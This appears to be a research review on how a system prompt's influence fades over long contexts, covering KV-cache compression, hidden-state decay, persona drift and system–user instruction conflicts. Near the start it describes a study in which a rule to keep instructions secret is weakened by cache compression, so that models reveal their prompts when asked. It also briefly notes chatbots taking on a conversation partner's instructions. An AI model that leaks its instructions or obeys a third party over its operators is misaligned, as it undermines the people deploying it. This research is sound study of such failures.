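The key-value cache grows with the context, so some systems save memory by discarding some of its entries. Once they discard the entries for a prompt token, no later position can attend to that token. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) used this to test which parts of a system prompt Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B needed. Each prompt contained an instruction about the answer, such as a required format, and a "defence" telling the model not to reveal its instructions. They compressed only the system prompt's entries, using five methods for choosing which to discard.

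When the defence came first, the models mostly kept following the instruction about the answer even at high compression, but they soon began to reveal the prompt when asked. At very high compression they revealed less, because too little of the text remained to reproduce. With the order reversed, their compliance with the instruction about the answer fell much faster.

Much of this difference came from which entries the methods kept. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it discards much of an instruction near the beginning. Chen, Geh and colleagues adapted each method to keep the same fraction of both instructions:

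entries kept from X / tokens in X = entries kept from Y / tokens in Y

With StreamingLLM, this improved the average of the gains in instruction-following and secrecy by 0.22 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 would be the largest possible gain. With the other four methods, the improvement was at most 0.05. Treating the two instructions equally isn't enough if a method discards the wrong tokens. K-Norm, one of the five methods, already removed the two instructions at similar rates but still performed poorly.

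The models computed the cache entries before any were discarded, so the remaining entries could already contain information from the missing ones. This may be why an instruction can still work after most of its entries are gone, and it fits the evidence that OLMo-2 condenses an instruction at its final token. The fraction of prompt tokens still in the cache is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the instruction the model can use.

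Researchers can instead leave the entries in place and mask them from attention. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* did this with the 1,850-token instruction, and accuracy fell to slightly below that of the optimiser's starting prompt. The improvement therefore depended on the model having access to the instruction, even though it attended only weakly to much of the text.

Masking can also impair a model for reasons unrelated to the instructions. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker from the input of a small model always trained with it, prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. An experiment that masks this marker along with the system prompt could cause a similar failure. Masking also leaves a gap in the positions the model can read. In Liu's experiments, masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, whereas leaving the same filler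 visible did not lower it.

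## How much of the prompt remains in the hidden state thousands of tokens later?

In the small pretrained models that Xiang tested, a short prompt's trace in the hidden state shrinks to roughly a tenth of its early size over a thousand tokens. The measurements stop at 2,048 tokens and don't include any models trained to follow instructions, so any figure for a real system prompt after 10,000 or 100,000 tokens is an extrapolation.

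### Two prompts, one continuation

To measure how much of a prompt remains in the hidden state, Xiang compares two runs that differ only in the prompt. One might begin "It was raining in Paris today" and the other "It was snowing in Paris today". If the model continued each prompt freely, the hidden states would soon differ simply because the generated text did.

Xiang therefore follows both prompts with the same passage of Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with either. The prompt offset at a given layer is

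Δ(t) = h(x′, c, t) − h(x, c, t)

where x and x′ are the two prompts, c is the shared continuation, and h is the residual stream at the t-th token of c.

A single offset is noisy, and part of it depends on the passage. Xiang averages it over 16 consecutive tokens and then looks for the part that eight different passages have in common:

S(t) = average over coordinates j of [mean over passages of Δⱼ(t)]² / σⱼ²

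Here σⱼ measures how much coordinate j of the hidden state varies from passage to passage. Squaring an average of only eight passages would count some chance variation as signal, so Xiang instead multiplies together the offsets from different passages. If S falls as t^(−2α), the offset itself falls as t^(−α), so α measures how fast the trace of the prompt fades. The variation between passages stays about the same as the text grows (except in one untrained model), so the prompt becomes harder to detect at the same rate as the offset shrinks.

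The main experiments use 400 pairs of prompts, 100 of each of four kinds: a sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences.

### A decay close to a power law

The table gives α averaged over the four kinds of pair. The untrained networks have the same architecture but random weights.

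| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The prompt's offset in the hidden state shrinks roughly as t^(−α) as the text grows. Beyond the first layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the trace of the prompt fade faster. For comparison, a fixed prompt's share of uniform attention eventually shrinks with an exponent of 1. Between t = 16 and t = 1,024 the text becomes 64 times longer, so at α = 0.6 the offset falls to 64^(−0.6), or about 8 per cent of its earlier size. It would fall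 to 1.6 per cent at α = 1, and only to 22 per cent at the 0.36 of untrained Pythia-160m.

How different the two prompts are has little effect on how quickly the offset between their hidden states shrinks. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, two unrelated sentences produce a larger offset than a single changed word, but the decay exponent α is nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.69 respectively. The offset between paraphrases shrinks most slowly, with an exponent of 0.59. In the untrained network, the kind of difference has almost no effect on the rate.

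Part of this decay comes from changes in the offset's direction rather than its size. If a prompt pushes the hidden state one way in a passage about castles and another way in a passage about beetles, the two pushes partly cancel when averaged. Removing this cancellation lowers the exponents in the deep layers of trained Pythia-160m from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57. A later layer that could take the current topic into account would therefore have access to slightly more of the prompt than α suggests.

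The trained Qwen models also stop following a steady power law at the longest lengths. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the exponent drops to between 0.23 and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and to between 0.38 and 0.53 from the third layer upwards in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xiang rules out a statistical bias, an attention sink that differs between the two prompts, and the structure of the Wikipedia passages as explanations. In the first layer of the smaller model, attention to the prompt swings by about 30 per cent around a 1/t decline, and the offset follows those swings. Xiang suspects the rotary position encoding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the decay slows in the larger model's deeper layers and not in its first two.

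The slowdown makes extrapolation uncertain. At token 100,000, the offset would be about 0.5 per cent of its size at token 16 if α stayed at 0.6, or about 1.3 per cent if α fell to 0.4 after token 1,024.

The offset doesn't reach zero in either case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different token sequences almost never produce exactly the same hidden state at their last token. The weights that would allow it have probability zero under random initialisation, and gradient descent doesn't lead to them. Two prompts followed by the same thousand tokens are still different sequences, so some difference survives. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, and it doesn't establish how large the difference is. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstruct whole inputs from hidden states,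 but their method uses the hidden state at every position, including those of the prompt, so its success doesn't show that the prompt is easy to read from a late token alone.

### A theorem about the very long run

Physicists call it the no-hair theorem that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang borrows the name for a proof that the prompt offset must eventually vanish as the shared text grows. For a transformer with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, let δ(t) be the length of the offset vector after the last layer. Then

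δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model's weights but not on t or P.

The proof requires attention scores to stay between fixed limits −B and B, which they do because each layer normalises its input before computing queries and keys. These limits cap the prompt's share of attention at P·e^(2B)/(P + t), a form of dilution that *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) also derives. The proof also requires that the vectors entering the normalisation steps (apart from the token embeddings) never get too close to zero, since rescaling a tiny vector would magnify any small difference in it. Xiang checked this second condition on sequences of about a thousand tokens and found a comfortable margin almost everywhere, but a thin one in the first block of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The proof doesn't cover sliding-window layers or scores that grow with context length.

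Its central step bounds the offset at one layer by the offset at the layer below. For the i-th token of the continuation,

δₗ(i) ≤ K₁ δₗ₋₁(i) + (K₂/i) Σⱼ δₗ₋₁(j) + K₃ P/i, where j runs from 1 to i

The first term is the difference at the same token one layer down, which the residual stream carries upwards. The second is the relay path, an average of the offsets at all continuation tokens so far. The third is the direct path from the prompt, whose share of attention shrinks as 1/i.

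The logarithms come from the relay term. The continuation tokens enter the first layer identical in both runs, so that layer has only the direct term, P/i. In the second layer, the relay term averages P/j over all earlier tokens j. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i is roughly ln i, that average is about P ln i / i. Each further layer can add another factor of ln i, but the denominator eventually outgrows any fixed number of these factors.

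So two prompts lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities once enough identical text comes after them. The theorem still allows a lasting influence over many tokens, because differences of about 1/t at each step t shrink while their sum grows without limit.

For trained models, the bound is uninformative at any practical length. In a 12-layer network, even if C and P were both 1, it would allow an offset of about 10¹¹ at t = 1,000, far larger than the hidden states themselves. Xiang estimates that the bound becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores for a single query. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, this gap is typically 17 to 18, which makes e^Δ more than 10 million. For a 28-token prompt, the bound would become informative only after a continuation of well over 280 million tokens,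 and the deeper layers would need far more. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it.

### Why untrained networks keep more

A simplified model that Xiang solves exactly does account for most of the untrained networks. Every head attends equally to all tokens, and layer l multiplies what it reads by a fixed gain gₗ:

δₗ(i) = δₗ₋₁(i) + gₗ/(P + i) · [P + Σⱼ δₗ₋₁(j)]

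Suppose a prompt has 28 tokens, each with an offset of 1, and the first two layers each have a gain of 0.66 (the values Xiang fitted to untrained Pythia-1b). At the thousandth token after the prompt, the first layer gives an offset of 0.66 × 28/1,028, or 0.018. The second layer adds another 0.018 by attending to the prompt directly and 0.043 by attending to the thousand tokens after it, which picked up some of the offset in the first layer. After two layers, more than half of the offset has therefore been relayed through tokens outside the prompt.

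With one gain per layer, this model closely matches the decay curves in all fifteen layers measured in untrained Pythia-1b. From the first layer's curve alone, it estimates a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, compared with a true average of 25.7. It fails in the first layers of untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Xiang tentatively attributes this failure to a different arrangement of attention and MLP within each layer.

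Xiang separates the two paths in a real network by splitting each attention head's output into the part from prompt tokens and the part from continuation tokens. The table shows the results for layer 11 of Pythia-160m at three points in training. The last column is relay's part of the squared offset at about 1,000 tokens.

| Training step | α, direct path | α, relay path | α, measured offset | Relay's share |
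|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Before training, the relay part barely fades and makes up nearly all of the late offset. By training step 512 it fades noticeably, so the prompt's trace shrinks faster.

The last row is harder to interpret because the offset fades faster than either of its parts. This can happen when the parts point in opposite directions. If they are 5 and −4 at first and 3 and −2.8 later, each has shrunk by less than half, but their sum has dropped from 1 to 0.2. Some of the opposition arises because any attention that moves off the prompt must go to the continuation. Xiang regards only the sum as reliable at this stage. The evidence that training suppresses relay therefore comes from the early steps, and a share of 0.53 doesn't mean that a trained model gets half of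 its information about the prompt through relay.

### The first billion tokens of training

Pythia's developers released versions of the model from many points in training, which lets Xiang date the change. Up to step 128 (roughly 0.3 billion training tokens), the exponents and the nearly uniform attention are close to those of the random network. By step 512 (roughly 1 billion tokens), α in layer 11 has risen from 0.41 to 0.68. The change is therefore over before the model has completed half a per cent of its training.

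Attention becomes selective over the same period. In the twelfth layer, attention entropy, scaled so that 1 means a head spreads its attention evenly, falls from 0.95 to 0.54 between steps 128 and 512. Attention sinks come later, so they can't have started the faster decay. Up to step 1,000, the first token receives at most 0.3 per cent of attention in every layer Xiang examined. The first layer also changes late, with α staying near 0.72 until step 1,000 and reaching 0.96 by step 4,000.

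Once sinks have formed, attention weights poorly indicate how much of the prompt remains. Attention to the prompt predicts α well only between about steps 512 and 1,000. Before then, it does not capture the information arriving by relay, and afterward much of it goes to the first token and to punctuation within the prompt, which carry little that distinguishes one prompt from another. A head's share of attention on the prompt can therefore stay steady while the prompt's trace in the hidden state fades.

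It is less clear why training has this effect. Xiang repeated the measurements after shuffling the sentences of the Wikipedia passages. The untrained Pythia-160m network showed no change, but the deep layers of the trained models lost the prompt more slowly. In the last layer of Pythia-1b, the exponent for a one-word change fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Coherent recent text may contain more that a trained model can use, leaving less room for the prompt. Xiang hasn't tested this explanation, though it agrees with Liu's finding that competing text weakens retrieval far more than neutral filler does.

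### Adding attention back

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang cancelled it. The intervention adds

s · ln((q + 1)/P)

to the attention score between a later token at position q and each prompt token except the first. At full strength (s = 1), with a 28-token prompt and a token at position 1,000, this multiplies the prompt tokens' weights by about 36 before the softmax rescales them. A head that would otherwise attend evenly would then give the prompt about half of its attention, however long the text became.

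As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. The cost to the model is measurable as perplexity, which rises as the model predicts text less well. These are the results for trained Pythia-160m, with α taken from layer 11:

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | α, placebo | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
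| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.59 | +7.1% | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

Damage to the model doesn't explain the slower decay. Boosting the prompt at s = 0.75 harms prediction less than the full placebo does, yet brings α down to 0.36 instead of 0.53. In layer 6, however, the placebo also lowers α, from 0.56 to 0.34, probably because the boosted tokens come straight after the prompt and already carry some of its information.

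At initialisation, the same boost removes nearly all of the decay, reducing α in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06. Xiang also tried a separate boost for each head, fitted to stop that head's attention to a typical prompt token from falling. In the trained model this made the offset grow slightly with distance, but it raised perplexity by at least 140 per cent, so the network was no longer working normally.

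Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the decay in these networks, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that enough extra attention can offset the decay. A boost that increases with length adds more and more of the prompt, so it could flatten the curve even if something other than dilution had caused part of the fall. The evidence for dilution is strongest in the untrained Pythia networks, where uniform attention and relay alone reproduce the curves.

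Perplexity rises partly because the Wikipedia passages are unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompt doesn't help predict them. In a preliminary run on text that the model had generated from the prompt, the full boost raised perplexity by 8.3 per cent and the placebo by 10.8 per cent. The decay was similar on this text, with exponents within 0.1 of those for human-written passages.

### Moving away from the prompt

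Other researchers measure drift inside the model without holding the text fixed. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, record how far the hidden state moves from where it was at the end of the prompt:

D(t) = ‖h(t) − h(0)‖

Across nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the last layer's hidden state drifted further from its value at the final prompt token as the models generated more text. Larger models drifted no less than smaller ones. Marwah and colleagues interpret the growing drift as a departure from the context of the task.

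D, the distance the hidden state has moved from its starting point, would be large even in a model that kept all the information in its prompt. The hidden state at "castle" differs from the one at the end of a question because the current word is different and so is the word that should come next. Suppose two prompts precede the same text, and after 100 tokens each run's hidden state is a distance of 100 from where it started. The two hidden states could still be 50 apart, which would mean a strong trace of the prompt remains, or only 1 apart, which would mean hardly any does. D is 100 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the prompt offset, which measures how far apart the two runs are.

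The distance does work as a warning sign of repetitive text, identifying the most repetitive outputs on its own with an AUROC of at least 0.93. Low attention to the prompt did worse than chance, at 0.31, so the model tended to attend more to the prompt when its outputs were most repetitive. Marwah and colleagues still give attention the largest weight in their combined index of "fatigue" because they consider it the signal closest to instruction-following. Their outputs were at most 120 tokens long, and they state that the index doesn't detect failures to follow instructions unless these also show up as repetition.

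The same difficulty affects a more specific measure in larger models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B during long conversations, along a direction that separates the default assistant from other roles. In conversations about philosophy or therapy, the activations often moved away from the assistant end or started further from it. In coding conversations they stayed in place, and in writing tasks they sometimes moved back towards the assistant end. If the models were losing the prompt because of length alone, the movement would not depend on the topic in this way, so much of it probably reflects what the conversation was about.

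### Larger and instruction-tuned models

The closest thing to a replication of Xiang's result is *Production and Perception in LLMs*, which measures the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. It tests five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. Each model writes 100 tokens of a poem when given a request such as "Please write a poem about a hedgehog". The paper then compares each token's probability after that request with its probability after a prompt that presents the poem and asks for a rating. The average gap at each token shows how much the prompt still matters there.

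For Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, the researchers fitted the gap at token x between tokens 10 and 100 with

gap(x) = 0.0427 · e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

By this curve, the prompt's effect roughly halves over those 90 tokens. A power law with α = 0.6 would have cut it to a quarter, but the two studies measure different things, so their rates need not match. An exponential falls quickly to a floor, here 0.0016, while a power law keeps falling slowly towards zero. A hundred tokens are too few to tell which curve is right. The uncertainty on the floor runs from 0 to 0.0165, and other pairs of prompts gave floors of up to 0.025, more than half of the average gap.

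In all three instruction-tuned models, the prompt's effect was strongest at the start of the poem and then declined. As a control, the researchers compared two differently worded requests for a poem. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap between request and rating approached the control gap, as it did in the base models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it levelled off well above the control gap. Instruction tuning may help a model retain what kind of task it was given, but these models also differ in architecture and training data. The prompts were also user messages, not system prompts.

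*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examines system prompts in 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. It compares activations with and without each of 20 system prompts over 100 queries and counts the layers where the similarity falls below a threshold. This shows how deep into the network a prompt's effect reaches, not how many tokens it lasts. Gressel and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters keeps using the prompt as it generates a reply. They don't indicate how this changes with distance from the prompt.

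Xiang's models have between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang notes that a model trained on dialogue may lose its system prompt at a different rate, because ordinary training strongly changes relay. All the experiments ran on one laptop, so repeating them on small instruction-tuned models would take little compute.

The short prompts also limit the results. Xiang's sentences average about 30 tokens, whereas a commercial system prompt can run to thousands. Under uniform attention, the direct path from a prompt of P tokens shrinks as P/(P + t) after t further tokens. Between t = 16 and t = 1,024, a 28-token prompt's share falls to 4 per cent of its earlier value, but a 7,000-token prompt's falls only to 87 per cent. A long system prompt could therefore keep its overall influence for much longer. The share of a single rule within it would also decline slowly, but it would be very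 small from the beginning because attention is spread over the whole prompt.

Xiang's main prompts also weren't instructions. A sentence about rain in Paris does little to help the model predict an unrelated article about a castle. An instruction like "Answer only in French" applies to every sentence the model writes, while a rule about refunds matters only in the few replies where a customer asks for one. Li, Campbell and colleagues found that a usable representation of a task often forms just before the model needs it. If system instructions work the same way, an average over arbitrary tokens could show almost no trace of the refund rule, even though the model would still read the rule from the cache when a customer asked for a refund.

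## Does the model's own earlier text carry the instruction forward?

A model's own earlier replies can carry an instruction forward, most easily when the instruction affects every sentence. After "Answer only in French", the first reply is in French because of the prompt. By the tenth reply, the context also contains nine French replies, and the model might well continue in French without the prompt. With a rule about refunds, the earlier replies contain no examples of the rule being followed until a customer asks for a refund. Earlier replies can also preserve mistakes, because if the model switches to English, that English becomes part of the text it continues from.

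### What survives in freely written text

The prompt offset excludes the text path by design. In a separate test, Xiang let Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m write their own continuations, 32 for each prompt. The prompts described three short scenes, with variants that changed one detail, the wording, the genre or the language.

A classifier then predicted which of two prompts had produced a short stretch of the text, 32 tokens long for Qwen and 8 for Pythia. Its only input was which tokens occurred in that stretch, not the hidden states. At token 512, it could still identify the prompt's language with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It could no longer identify the detail, wording or genre.

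This seems to conflict with the decay inside the network. In layers 3 to 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the prompt's language fades from the hidden state with an exponent of 0.54 to 0.65, not much slower than a single changed word (0.61 to 0.69). But those exponents describe how much the prompt still matters when the earlier text is the same. In free generation, the earlier text depends on the prompt as well. If x is the prompt and y(t) the token at position t, the probability of a whole continuation is

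p(y | x) = p(y(1) | x) × p(y(2) | x, y(1)) × p(y(3) | x, y(1), y(2)) × …

Suppose the prompt x directly affected only the first twenty factors. The rest of the text would still depend on x, because every later factor depends on the first twenty tokens. The prompt only has to get the model to start in French, and the model can then continue in French from what it has written.

However, the model's earlier text doesn't correct errors. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 continuations per scene switched language, mostly to Chinese. Text that has already switched makes the model more likely to continue in the new language, though a prompt that the model still attends to can make it return to French. If each sentence had a 1 per cent chance of switching and no text ever switched back, only about 60 per cent of continuations would still be in French after 50 sentences.

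Xiang infers that the text itself, rather than a memory of the prompt, preserved the language. This is plausible, but the prompt stayed in the context throughout, so the test can't rule out that the prompt still had some influence. Failing to detect genre is also weak evidence that it had disappeared, since eight tokens are enough to recognise French but rarely enough to recognise a news report. The prompts were also passages for the model to continue rather than instructions.

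### How one answer shifts the next

To measure how a model's earlier words affect its later ones, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed a single word. The model receives a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and the experimenter inserts either "Yes" or "No" as its answer. The user then asks something else about chess, such as whether it is physically demanding. If ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers "Yes" to the second question, the effect of the first answer is

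κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No")

Armstrong tested 3,600 pairs of questions on 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The inserted word changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except Qwen3-0.6B, where the change was 71 points. The second answer didn't always move in the same direction as the first, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did for only 19 per cent of the pairs.

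"Yes" and "No" produce different hidden states at the answer token, and much of that difference lies along one direction that all the topics share. Removing this direction from a band of layers left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75 per cent in the instruction-tuned models.

Armstrong then looked for the attention heads that pass the earlier answer on to later positions, and copied the outputs of each model's ten highest-ranked heads from the "Yes" run into the "No" run at every position after the answer. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, these heads reproduced the whole effect or more (106 to 144 per cent), because the remaining heads had the opposite effect. They reproduced 41 to 79 per cent in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28 to 40 per cent in those with 70 to 72 billion. Ten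 random heads never reproduced more than 10 per cent.

The effect therefore involves more heads in larger models, but not necessarily a larger proportion of them. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 heads and Qwen2.5-72B has 5,120, so ten heads are 3 per cent of the first and 0.2 per cent of the second. A handful of heads that accounts for how a small model responds to its system prompt may account for little of the same behaviour in a large one.

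The system prompt can also change the effect of earlier text. With a prompt to answer as a survey respondent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's second answer moved in the same direction as its first for 12 per cent of pairs. With a prompt to act as a helpful assistant, it did so for 81 per cent, and the ten heads that had carried the effect now counteracted it. Armstrong found no such reversal in the other five models tested this way. So in at least one model, the effects of the prompt and the earlier text don't simply add up.

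These conversations are only a few lines long, and the answers in them are single words that the models did not generate. The experiment shows that answers presented as a model's own affect its next answer, but it does not show how long the effect lasts.

### Earlier text that works against the instruction

When a model has departed from its instructions, its replies become examples of ignoring them. Robinette and colleagues found that when every earlier reply broke an instruction, Llama 3 70B's compliance fell to 16 per cent after 50 turns. A conversation partner's text can have a similar effect, as it did on the chatbots that gradually took on the other speaker's instructions.

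*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* describes this problem in agents that work through mazes, household tasks, online shopping and games. As the history grew, the agents' attention to their own earlier replies rose steadily and their attention to the system prompt fell. Their attention to incoming messages stayed about the same, even though those messages were accumulating too, so the longer history alone doesn't explain the shift.

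Much of this attention followed a diagonal pattern. The twentieth token of a new reply, for example, attended strongly to tokens around the twentieth position in earlier replies. Copying the form of previous actions would produce this pattern, but the attention weights don't prove that copying caused the failures.

The paper also compares three ways of handling the history. The agent keeps everything, keeps only the last six rounds, or lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then cuts it back to the latest one. These are the average scores over eight tasks:

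| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did better on average with less history, even though they lost information. Clearing removes the environment's messages along with the agent's replies, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the agent no longer imitating its earlier replies. Some tasks also depend on the older material. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on the household tasks with full history and 54.5 with periodic clearing.

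A training experiment points more directly to the agent's habits. At each step, the researchers generated one action from the full history and another from recent rounds only, then trained the model to prefer the one based on recent rounds. This raised Qwen3-8B's average with a full history from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9.

### The same audio after a fresh start and a long conversation

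A long history can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to what it has said. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. They played each model the same 90 seconds of audio twice, once with an empty cache and once after a long conversation, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

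H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over tokens i

The average entropy was 0.28 after the fresh start, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.3 tokens, and 7.76 after the long conversation, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2,300. The audio, position indices and sampling settings were identical, so the cached history must have caused the difference.

Both models keep about four minutes of history and discard the oldest cache entries as new ones arrive. Never discarding the first entry, which acts as an attention sink, was enough to prevent gibberish in all 30 test runs, so the content of the models' earlier speech was not the main problem.

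Repetition depended more on the models' own words. Kim and colleagues forced two models, PersonaPlex and Moshi, to say "purple" up to 32 times and then let them speak freely for 20 seconds. Neither model said the word unless it had first been forced to. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28.4 per cent of PersonaPlex's words and less than 10 per cent of Moshi's.

Two remedies tested on Moshi help separate the causes. Without either, 26 of 40 long runs became repetitive and all 40 eventually produced gibberish. Penalising recently used words eliminated the repetition but left gibberish in every run. Keeping the first cache entry eliminated the gibberish and reduced repetitive runs to four, so losing that entry had also contributed to the repetition. Comparing a fresh conversation with a long one would not have distinguished these causes.

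### Which conversations move the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* studies a different kind of drift, away from the persona a model learns in training. The researchers averaged a model's activations while it gave ordinary assistant replies, then subtracted its average activations while it fully played other characters, such as a ghost or a jester. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, measures how close the model is to its default persona.

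In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature or describe their experiences. The models had no system prompt, so this drift can't be a loss of prompted instructions.

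The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The paper concludes that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, the model's own earlier text contributes little to this drift.

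But the 10 per cent figure weakens that conclusion. If only the latest message mattered and successive messages were unrelated, the message would explain 27 to 38 per cent of the change in position, about half the share it explains of the position itself. The much lower figure suggests that successive messages were similar, as they would be in a conversation entirely about therapy. The latest message is then correlated with the earlier turns, so the regression can't separate its effect from theirs. Inserting a coding question late in a therapy conversation would be a better test.

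### Separating the prompt from the text

Stable behaviour doesn't show that a model is still consulting its system prompt. If the fiftieth reply is in French, the prompt, the previous 49 replies or both could be responsible. To separate them, a researcher can vary the prompt and the earlier replies independently while keeping the user's messages fixed. Let b(X, Y) be the probability of a French answer when the prompt asks for language X and the earlier replies are in language Y, with F for French and E for English. Then

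b(F, F) − b(E, E) = [b(F, F) − b(E, F)] + [b(E, F) − b(E, E)]

The first bracket is the effect of swapping the prompt late in an otherwise unchanged conversation, and the second is the effect of the earlier replies. If the first is close to zero, the prompt has little effect once the French replies are there.

The software must recompute the whole conversation after the swap. If it reuses the cached entries of later tokens, those entries may still contain information from the old prompt, and the experiment will remove only the direct path. Deleting the prompt tests whether the French replies are enough on their own to keep the model writing in French, while replacing it tests whether they outweigh an instruction to write in English.

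Some experiments have made similar comparisons over short texts. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, two of the three instruction-tuned models still responded clearly to a change of prompt at the end of a 100-token poem. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give Llama-3.1-8B the persona of either a terse nurse or an anxious coding bootcamp graduate, then ran both versions over identical tokens. Replacing the nurse version's cache entries with the graduate version's moved a late layer's hidden state towards the graduate persona. Word choice can't explain this shift, because the words were the same.

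That result covers one pair of personas and 50 generated tokens, and a shift in the hidden state doesn't necessarily change behaviour. In a related test, the same researchers replaced cache entries only in layers 1 to 8. The entries in those layers then closely matched the graduate version's, but the model used none of the graduate's characteristic phrases.

Robinette and colleagues' experiment varied the instruction and the earlier replies independently, so it provides the comparison over a longer conversation. Subtracting their results for Llama 3 70B gives these contributions, in percentage points:

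| Contribution to compliance | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, when all earlier replies follow it | 32.5 | 26.4 | 18.2 |
| Replies that follow rather than break the instruction, with the instruction absent | 33.6 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

When the instruction was present and every earlier reply had followed it, compliance fell only from 83 to 78 per cent between turns 10 and 50. Over the same turns, compliance came to depend less on the instruction, whose contribution fell by almost half, and more on the earlier replies, whose contribution rose by half.

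The instruction still contributed 18 points at turn 50, so the earlier replies had not made it redundant. But its success had come to depend much more on those replies. When all of them broke the instruction, its contribution fell from 42 points at turn 10 to 7.5 at turn 50. The instruction was in a user message and the researchers had rewritten the replies, so the figures might differ for a system prompt followed by a model's own replies.

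## When system and user instructions conflict, where is the outcome decided?

Researchers can predict well which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it generates any output. But they haven't found a single place in the network where the outcome is decided, and their probes may partly detect the kind of conflict rather than a decision about it. Most of this evidence comes from single-turn prompts and from models that usually follow the user's instruction. In longer conversations, more failures occur because the model's reasoning never mentions the system instruction or the conflict.

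Suppose the system prompt says "Always respond with valid JSON" and the user asks for an explanation of machine learning in plain English. No reply can satisfy both, and if the developer's software expects JSON, a helpful paragraph of prose will break it.

### How often the system instruction wins

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested conflicts of this kind with 1,200 prompts. These combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English against French or at least 300 words against fewer than 50, and each pair was tried both ways round. A program checked which constraint the reply satisfied. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the constraint, for the shorter prompts only. In the last column, the system message adds "You must always follow this constraint".

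| Model | Constraint alone | System constraint, user asks for the opposite | Same, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
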